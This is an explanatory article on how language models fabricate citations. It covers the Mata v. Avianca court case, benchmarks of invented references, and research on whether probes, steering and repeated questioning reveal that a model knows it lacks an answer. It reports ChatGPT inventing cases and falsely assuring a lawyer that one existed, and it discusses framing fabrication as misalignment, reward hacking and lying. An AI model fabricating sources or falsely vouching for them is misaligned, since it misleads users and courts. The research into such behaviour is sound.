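# Fabricated citations and internal uncertainty signals in language models

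## How models produce references that do not exist

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue, one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. When a user asks for sources, a model sometimes writes a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a work or court case that does not exist. These references often include names, a year and page numbers. Fabricated citations are a form of confabulation, a fluent false statement that appears where knowledge is missing, whether or not the speaker is aware of the gap. Researchers can check citations more easily than most other statements, because a search of the right catalogue usually shows whether the cited work exists.

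### An invented court case

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on an international flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT supplied invented cases, and Schwartz's side filed them. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned Schwartz, a colleague and their firm in an order that examines the cases in detail.

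One of the fabricated cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). This citation would refer to a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit court of appeals, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. ChatGPT also supplied a docket number, a panel of judges and excerpts from the opinion.

| Part | What made it plausible | What the court found |
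|---|---|---|
| Parties | A passenger suing an airline | No party named Varghese in the Eleventh Circuit's electronic records, which go back to 2010 |
| 925 F.3d 1339 | The volume is real and contains decisions from 2019 | The citation belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court |
| Docket number 18-13694 | A real Eleventh Circuit number | It belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
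| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All three are real federal appeals judges | Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
| Opinion | It discusses a real treaty and a real bankruptcy provision | The plaintiff's story changes midway, and the legal analysis is "gibberish" |

Almost every part had some anchor in the world. No decision joined them.

### Three ways a reference can fail

The text of *Varghese* cited other authorities, and Castel checked those too. Like *Varghese*, *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* is fabricated, and the cited page contains a dispute involving Maxwell House. *Begier v. I.R.S.* is a real Supreme Court decision, cited with the right name and page number, but it does not discuss the bankruptcy point for which *Varghese* cites it, so a reader who checked only that the case exists would have missed the error.

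A citation error falls between these, because it refers to a real work but gets some details wrong. In *GhostCite*, a study of invalid references in computer science, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example from a 2021 conference paper. The reference had the correct authors and venue, but the title was so far off that neither Google Scholar nor the bibliography DBLP returned it. They compare it with a reference to "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, for which they could find no matching work anywhere.

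The line between a citation error and a fabrication is not sharp. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) classifies a discrepancy as an error if the faulty details still point to the same work, and as a fabrication if they identify a different one. This test is sensible, but one of the authorities cited in *Varghese* is hard to classify this way. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, but ChatGPT attributed it to the Eleventh Circuit, dated it 2008, and gave a page belonging to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe, so the citation combines the name of one decision with the numbers of another.

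Results depend a good deal on what a study counts as a fabricated reference. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as valid. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) also checked authors, year, venue and identifier. They found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got the title right in 46% of references at best and the entire reference right in about 10%. Court filings show a different mix of errors. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

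### One token at a time

A model without a search tool has no catalogue to consult. It has its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted text well, and it has the conversation so far. From these it builds a reference in a loop:

1. Software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.
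3. Software picks one token, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text.
4. The loop starts again, with the new token now part of the text to continue.

The probability of a whole reference is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits the preceding text, not whether the finished string refers to anything. Whether a reference is real affects these probabilities only indirectly, when the training text repeated a real reference so often that its actual continuation is by far the most probable.

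Suppose, for illustration, that a reference has five parts (author, topic words, venue, year and page) and that each part has ten plausible options. These combine into 100,000 plausible references. If the field contains fifty real papers, at most one in 2,000 of those references exists. The first words of a famous paper's title nearly determine the rest of its reference. When the paper is obscure, the parts are almost unconstrained, and the model assembles a reference from parts that are each common in the field. Xu and colleagues describe the process similarly, and their data fit this account. The titles that recurred most across runs were famous ones, such as the image-analysis paper "U-Net". The share of invalid references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025, and training text covers the most recent years least.

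*Zicherman* shows the loop unusually clearly. The real decision is in volume 516 of the *United States Reports*. ChatGPT gave the right volume number but the wrong series, the *Federal Reporter*, and then a court and year that fit the wrong series. It wrote "11th Cir. 2008", and volume 516 of that series does contain Eleventh Circuit decisions from 2008. ChatGPT made the same error with *In re BDC 56 LLC*, where volume 330 is correct, the series is wrong, and the year matches the wrong series. This is a reconstruction, since the court record contains ChatGPT's words but not the probabilities behind them. But the pattern is what one would expect from a procedure that never revises a token and chooses each new one based on those already written.

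A model can also continue with a sentence such as "I know of no such case". Researchers call this abstention, which means declining to answer because the information is missing. Schwartz's first prompt asked only for an argument, and the reply contained no case law. The model produced the cases when he typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases". Naboulsi later found in controlled tests that asking for citations sharply increases fabrication in chat-ready models.

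### How common fabrication is

Xu and colleagues asked thirteen models for references in forty areas of computer science, ten, twenty or thirty at a time, and checked the titles against bibliographic databases and the web. They marked 50.3% of the 331,809 references invalid because no real title matched closely enough. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest invalid rate, at 14.2%, and Tencent's small Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 94.9%. Among the better-known models, the rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate also varied widely by field, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. A manual check of 400 references marked invalid confirmed that 392 were invalid.

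These numbers are high partly because the prompt required a fixed number of references in a rigid format, which leads a model to go beyond the works it can recall. Xu and colleagues call the result a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use. The models also date from December 2024 to September 2025, so the benchmark describes an earlier generation than the one in use in late 2026. A 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which Naboulsi cites, found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. That study set a different task, so the rates do not form a trend over time, and GPT-5's higher rate in the benchmark does not mean it is three times worse than GPT-4.

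The evidence that search tools prevent fabricated references is weak. Xu and colleagues found that enabling online search had no consistent effect across models, but they enabled it together with chain-of-thought prompting (instructions to reason in steps), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products, which fetch documents from a case-law database before answering. Those rates include false statements about real cases as well as invented cases. A model with search can still fail to find the right document or describe it incorrectly.

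Far fewer invented references reach print than models generate. In 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references, or roughly one in every 3,000 references. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 were citation errors. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the invalid references predate chatbots, and a few may point to restricted documents, so the rise is better evidence than the total that models contributed. Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that found more than 100 hallucinated citations.

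Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most mere allegations and is not meant to cover every fake citation in court filings. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people who represent themselves.

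Charlotin's worldwide count of cases has recently fallen, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth. Legal Reader had seen a sign of acceleration in the United States, which produced 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the worldwide decline. That is plausible, but the number of court decisions he counts also depends on how carefully lawyers check, how quickly judges rule and how soon he learns of a ruling. There is also no count of AI-assisted filings from which to calculate a rate. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the same fall, along with a warning that the risks now extend beyond hallucinations.

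### Signals inside the model

Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith, in part because Schwartz admitted under oath that he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Unlike that admission, ChatGPT's replies are poor evidence of whether the model distinguished the invented case from a real one. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes, rather than its statements, to find out whether anything in it separates real references from invented ones.

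A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. It uses the final layer's hidden state to calculate the probabilities for the next token. An internal signal is any measurable property of hidden states or output probabilities that differs between sound and unsound answers. A model that writes one token at a time could still have such signals, because it does a great deal of computation to produce each token.

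A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read such a signal. In its simplest form, it multiplies the hidden state *h* by a set of weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1: p = σ(w·h + b). To build probes of this kind for citations, Chen and colleagues had models generate references and labelled each part of each reference right or wrong using the catalogue OpenAlex. They then trained the probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's hidden states over the tokens of each part. They put all references on the same topic into either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not score well merely by recognising the topic.

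AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random fabricated reference above a random real one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two fabricated references scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The fabricated reference scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not account for how rare fabrications are. In a bibliography of 1,000 references with 50 fabrications, a detector that catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of real references would flag 45 fabricated references and 95 real ones.

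Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of ten references and eight exist, it is well calibrated on those ten. A model that gave every real reference 99% confidence and every fabricated one 95% would have a perfect AUROC, because every real reference would rank above every fabricated one. Its calibration would be very poor, and anyone who took the 95% at face value would believe that the fabricated references almost certainly exist.

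A probe can detect information that the model never uses in writing its answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers work with features, which are directions in hidden states that respond to a recognisable property. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For example, a feature might be strong when a prompt names a famous case and weak when it names *Varghese*. Steering means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of its direction *d* to the hidden state, h + αd. If strengthening the feature makes the model describe *Varghese* at length, and weakening it makes the model abstain even about the famous case, then the feature affects the answer.

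### Misalignment, mistakes and the word "know"

Whether such signals amount to knowledge affects how one classifies the failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that it knows are incorrect. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

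Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering to address mistakes: making systems more capable, not deploying them where the stakes are extreme, automatically checking their actions, and releasing them gradually. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, if that fails, controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

They acknowledge using "know" in a very broad sense. On their fuller definition, behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words; it counts if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activations. An extrinsic reason would be behind the harm if the system told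 a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the system, was at a funeral. The definition is broad enough that their examples of misalignment include loan software biased against a minority group.

Neither definition mentions invented references, so applying them to *Varghese* goes beyond the paper. If nothing inside ChatGPT distinguished *Varghese* from a real decision, the invention looks like a mistake. If a probe could have identified *Varghese* as invented, it would still be doubtful that the model knew in the everyday sense of the word. The case that it knew in the broad sense would be much stronger, but that definition also requires the factor to be a reason for the harmful output, not just something a probe can detect. This leaves open whether writing an invented reference despite an internal sign that the model doesn't know counts as a mistake.

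## Three answers to whether the model knew

Whether a model knew that it was inventing a reference depends on what it would have had to know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a small test that helps to separate the possibilities. They asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the university was Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek-R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT.

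### Four things a model might know

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote its title, it might have known any of these:

1. the true title;
2. that it did not have the title;
3. that the title it was writing was false;
4. that its developer would not want it to write a false title.

Each answer can be true without the next. A model can have the true title and still write a false one. If it gives the true title a 90% probability, sampling tokens according to their probabilities will produce something else about one time in ten.

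A model can also register that it lacks an answer without knowing that its guess is false. If a user asks for a stranger's birthday, the model might pick a date at random, and one guess in 365 would be right. A guessed dissertation title, by contrast, is almost certain to be wrong because there are so many plausible titles. Still, a model could register that it lacks the title without inferring that its guess is almost certainly wrong.

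Finally, a model can know that a title is false without knowing that its developer objects to it. Someone testing bibliography software may want made-up titles, and a model that mistook the question for such a request would have no reason to withhold them. Shah and colleagues' rule for telling misalignment from mistakes depends on what the model knows about its developer's intentions. Research on internal signals rarely examines that knowledge and mostly concerns whether the model registers that an answer is missing or that a statement is false.

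### An unknowing error

The simplest answer is that the model did not know it was making an error. In this view, which Naboulsi describes as dominant, the model does not know the reference, cannot retrieve it and writes the most plausible substitute. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the best argument for this view, a mathematical one.

Kalai and Vempala study base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not gone through post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no rule. A model can infer that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that comparison never appears in its training text, but it can't infer the title of a dissertation that the text never mentions. They also assume ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors and each document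 states at most one arbitrary fact.

The argument has three steps:

1. Divide the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents by the number of documents. This is a good estimate of the chance that another document would contain an unseen fact. To see why, take one document out at random: its fact disappears from the collection only if it appeared nowhere else.
2. A calibrated model gives the statements it has not seen, taken together, about as much probability as unseen facts have in real text.
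3. The model cannot tell unseen facts from plausible falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

Calibration here compares the model with text. Statements that the model generates with a given probability must, on average, occur with that probability in real writing. The result is a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents:

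hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the share from the first step, C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of documents. This simple form also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million documents each give the title of one dissertation. 200,000 of them give titles that appear in no other document, so M is 0.20. The other 800,000 documents cover 200,000 better-known dissertations. Suppose also that there are two million real dissertations and a trillion plausible false titles, and that miscalibration is 0.03. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0006 − 0.007, or about 0.16. At least 16% of the dissertation titles that the model writes will be false, even though its training data contained no false titles. A different learning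 algorithm could avoid this only by making the model less calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and to training text that includes replies of "I don't know". They also explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model assigned too much or too little total probability to its more likely statements, rescaling their probabilities together would improve its predictions, so little of this error remains once training has gone as far as it can.

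Their proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. The test contains equal shares of real answers and random wrong ones. The model's own probability serves as the verdict: an answer passes if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. They show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

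where V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of wrong ones and δ measures miscalibration. Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, and a model that gives every date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so every date fails, including the right one. The model's verdicts are therefore wrong on the half of the test that consists of real answers. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

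This is good support for the unknowing-error view. The errors that the theorem shows to be unavoidable happen because the model's own probabilities fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their bound explains invented references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references would then appear only once, so M would be small and the bound would force few errors. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides references. Limited capacity also fits an unknowing error, because a reference that the model failed to store is as unavailable as one it never saw, but this argument does not rest on the theorem.

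The bound also applies to base models, while people mostly use models that have gone through post-training. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, found that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so. A less calibrated model need not obey the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The errors of a post-trained chatbot therefore need further explanation. Naboulsi notes that if fabrication were only a limit on capability, it should depend only on how hard a citation is to produce. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the finding that a request for citations raises the fabrication rate while the model's parameters stay the same.

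The more direct objection is that a calibrated model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. To show that their bound is close to the best possible, Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that memorises every fact in its training text and divides its probability between those facts and everything it has not seen. With the invented numbers above, it would spread 80% of its probability over 400,000 remembered titles and 20% over a trillion others. Each remembered title would have a probability of two in a million, compared with two in ten trillion for each of the others.

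That model would write a false title about one time in five. Any title it remembered would be ten million times as likely as any title it made up, so its probabilities would show exactly which titles it had seen. They would not distinguish unseen real titles from unseen false ones. Of the four things a model might know, it would therefore have the information that an answer was missing, but not that a particular title was false. The construction is a mathematical device and would make a poor language model, but it shows that the bound can hold even when a model has information about its own gaps.

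Kalai and Vempala make the best argument that the model errs unknowingly, but they qualify that view. They cite research showing that models "know" when they are hallucinating, and find it consistent with their theorem, since even an ideal superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately.

Uncertainty of this kind can also show up in a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered each time, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who compares the replies can see that the model lacked the answer.

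### Knowing in a sense that matters

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, treat inconsistent answers about a reference as evidence that the model knew it was invented. They asked models, including GPT-4, who wrote the works they had just cited. The models often named different authors from one session to the next when the work was invented, but often named the right ones when it was real. "In this sense", the researchers write, a model "can be said to 'know'" when it is hallucinating references.

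Agrawal and colleagues gave the models no catalogue or search engine for these questions, so whatever information distinguished the invented works from the real ones must already have been in the models. They suggest that the fault may therefore lie in how a model generates text rather than in its training or in what it represents. They conclude that changes to generation can certainly help, but that it is less clear whether training has to change as well.

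Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked inside the model instead of asking it more questions. They made a bolder claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Lying ordinarily means saying something one believes to be false, so the title implies that the model knows its statement is false, whereas inconsistent author lists mainly show that it lacks an answer. Some writers use "lie" more loosely. Kalai and Vempala mention a usage in which a model lies whenever it contradicts its training data, which it could do without registering anything.

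One reason to call this knowledge is practical. If a model that fabricates citations already has information about what it doesn't know, developers can try to make it act on that information. Otherwise, they have to supply the information, for instance by connecting the model to a catalogue.

### A signal that is not yet knowledge

One can also accept that a signal exists and still deny that the model knows anything. A forester can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, but that doesn't mean the tree knows how old it is. Likewise, the information a probe reads from hidden states may be something the model doesn't know.

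Naboulsi takes this position about an experiment on Tülu-3-8B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. A probe trained on the model's hidden states could tell many fabricated citations from real ones. Naboulsi concludes only that a signal correlated with fabrication is present, and explicitly declines to claim that the model "represents or knows" that a citation is fake. Naboulsi had ruled out the stronger claim in a study plan registered before querying any model.

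Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) are nearly as cautious in *Do I Know This Entity?*, although their evidence goes further. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each model has features that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it cannot. They write that these features "potentially encode" a form of self-knowledge, which may be specific to recalling facts.

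Unlike Naboulsi, they also changed the signal. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained almost every time. But steering only slightly changed the model's answer when they asked whether it was sure it knew a name. This difference makes it hard to say simply that the model knows or does not know.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticise attempts to detect lies from hidden states on both empirical and conceptual grounds. A probe for fabricated citations might fail on citations unlike those it learned from, which is an empirical problem that better training data might solve. The conceptual problem would remain even if the probe never failed, because it might be responding to something that accompanies falsehood, such as unfamiliar wording, rather than to anything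 the model takes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors still have such problems, including failures under role-play and spurious correlations.

### How each view answers the others

Someone who thinks that fabrication is an unknowing error can reply that ignorance would also produce inconsistent answers. DeepSeek-V3's three dates show that it was guessing, but not that anything in it registered this. The researcher noticed the inconsistency by comparing separate sessions, and no single session contained the comparison. On this view, a signal that only a probe can read is no reason to describe the error differently if the model does not use it, just as a clerk who gives a wrong answer without opening the file that holds the right one has still made an honest mistake.

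Those who say the model knew can answer the point about separate sessions by noting that Agrawal and colleagues also asked models directly whether a work existed. A "no" to that question needs no comparison with other replies. Proponents can add that Kalai and Vempala's memorising model keeps a perfect record of what it has seen and still makes false statements at the rate the theorem predicts. Against the more cautious view, they can point to steering experiments, in which the features in Gemma 2 affect whether the model abstains, whereas tree rings do not affect a tree's behaviour. People, too, often know things they fail to use or cannot put into words.

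Those who hold the cautious view can answer the claim of an unknowing error with Naboulsi's probe, which separated invented references from real ones on new questions. No probe could do that if nothing inside the model distinguished them. Those who say the model knew have the harder task of establishing what the signal represents. Agrawal and colleagues define a hallucination as text with little or no grounding in the training data, which is different from a false statement. The false claim that people use only 10% of their brains is so common that it probably appears many times in a model's training data. A signal of unfamiliarity would miss that claim and would wrongly flag a real paper published after training ended. Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the title of a 2026 paper, where they write that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than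 truthfulness".

I think the cautious reply is a persuasive argument against using the word "lying", but a weaker one against the more modest claim that a model can register that it lacks an answer.

A signal of unfamiliarity may be a good guide to whether the model has anything to recall, although it predicts poorly whether a statement is false.

### Five points in dispute

The three views part on five points:

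1. Whether there is a signal. This means asking whether anything in a model's hidden states, probabilities or further answers separates fabricated references from real ones better than chance. The plainest version of the unknowing-error view needs the answer to be no. A weaker version allows for a signal that the model does not use.

2. What the signal tracks. It might track falsehood, a missing answer, an unfamiliar name or simply a hard question. These often occur together, so a detector can score well without revealing which one it has found. Naboulsi tested a measure of question difficulty separately and found that it barely predicted which citations were fabricated, but that leaves the other possibilities.

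3. Whether the signal affects the answer. Steering can test this, where a probe cannot, but an effect on questions about athletes or films would not guarantee the same effect on a bibliography.

4. Whether the model can report it. A model might abstain because of a signal and still answer wrongly when a user asks whether it is sure. It might also have learned to add a warning to every reference, which would say nothing about any particular one. A real report would have to change when the signal changes.

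5. What knowing requires. On the least demanding standard, it is enough that someone can extract the information from the model. A stricter one requires the model to use the information, and a stricter one still requires it to report the information or reason with it in new situations. Philosophers have proposed more formal standards for belief. Experiments can show which of these standards a model meets, but two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether DeepSeek-R1 knew that it had made up a dissertation.

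## What a model reveals when it is asked again

The easiest way to look for a signal is to ask the model more questions, because anyone can do that, while reading its hidden states requires access to the model itself. Agrawal and colleagues used this approach in a 2023 experiment. They compared invented references to the fruit fly in biology, because such references are common and easy to check, which makes them convenient to study. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but the design is still a good test of whether a model can tell references it invented from real ones.

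### The direct and indirect questions

They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if the search returned nothing. To test this method, four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One scientist's labels matched the Bing results for all 100 titles, and each of the other three matched for 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

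They then questioned each model about its own titles. They worded the direct question, whether the work exists, in three ways. The first was the question alone, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also supplied other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the title's score was the share of "yes" answers.

The indirect question was who wrote the work. The idea came from advice that detectives should interview people separately and ask open questions, because invented details are less likely to match than a plain yes or no. The researchers asked the model the question in three separate sessions. They then showed the same model its answers in pairs, asked how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and used the average as the score. In one of their examples, a model asked about "Communication Complexity and Applications: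 A Survey" named Mark Braverman and three others in one answer, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The overlap between these lists is zero.

For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.878 and the plain direct question 0.887. The indirect question worked best for ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Neither question worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models. Averaging the two scores gave the best results for every model.

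Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores for a random sample of thirty invented and thirty real titles from GPT-4. Twenty-six of the invented titles scored 0, and 19 of the real ones scored a perfect 1. Some invented titles scored well because they resembled a real book. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Another title with a perfect score, "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", is so close to the real *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM* that it is arguably a citation error rather than a fabrication.

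Real works could also score zero. Eight of the thirty real titles in ChatGPT's list did, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. The model had produced a genuine title but could not name its authors consistently.

These results count against the simplest version of the unknowing-error view, because GPT-4's further answers separated most of its invented titles from its real ones without any outside source. The evidence is much weaker for the small models, and the researchers call the method "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

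### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole experiment on models from 2025 and 2026. Several newer studies test parts of it, with mixed results.

The closest counterpart to the direct question is a test by Xu and colleagues, who gave their thirteen models 100 references, half valid and half invalid, and asked for a verdict on each. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, both the 50 invalid references and 88% of the valid ones.

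The apparent sharp decline from GPT-4's performance in 2023 is hard to interpret because the two tests differ in important ways. The references in the newer test came from published papers, not from the models, so authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones. The models could also search the web. And accuracy depends on the threshold a model uses to separate valid references from invalid ones, while AUROC does not. A model could label every reference invalid and still assign lower confidence to the invented ones. But a badly placed threshold cannot by itself push accuracy below 50%, so the result is still a reason to doubt that recent models are good at answering the direct question.

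Some research on checking citations now gives models lookup tools. The prompts in *HALLMARK* (2026), for example, suggest resolving a reference's identifier or searching for its title before giving a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to check a bibliography, but a verdict based on a database search is little evidence of whether the model could have told real citations from fabricated ones without it.

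The most useful new evidence on the indirect question comes from *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026). They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 real papers, and gave the models no way to abstain. They asked about each paper only once, so they did not measure consistency. They measured error as the share of names across the real and generated author lists that did not appear in both. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the other two.

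The researchers drew their sample from 1.9 million papers, 37% of which had at most two citations. If models also give varying answers about these little-cited papers, which seems likely, then the indirect question separates famous works from everything else more than it separates real works from invented ones. It may have done well in 2023 because the real titles that a model produces from memory are mostly famous. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a similar bias in ten newer models. The real works they cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

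A model that fails to name a paper's authors may still have information about them. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among four lists of authors, it did far better than chance. Even for papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing. The model may have got some answers right by matching researchers to their usual subjects. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists contained a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. How much a model seems to know can therefore depend on whether the question is open or multiple-choice.

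### Asking for a probability

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the model was. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two probabilities instead in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and mainly used base models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The model first answers a question. Researchers then show it the question and the answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next words, so the researchers do not have to sample many verdicts.

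Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Including twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped. In one illustration, the model judges whether James Monroe was the third US president, and the prompt also shows that two of its answers were Thomas Jefferson. The model can then use inconsistency among its answers as evidence, without a comparison across separate sessions.

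P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. To obtain it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864.

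The score also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. But a score trained only on trivia transferred unevenly to other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on completing passages of text.

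P(IK) might simply measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers trained it in two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had learned from different text, and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
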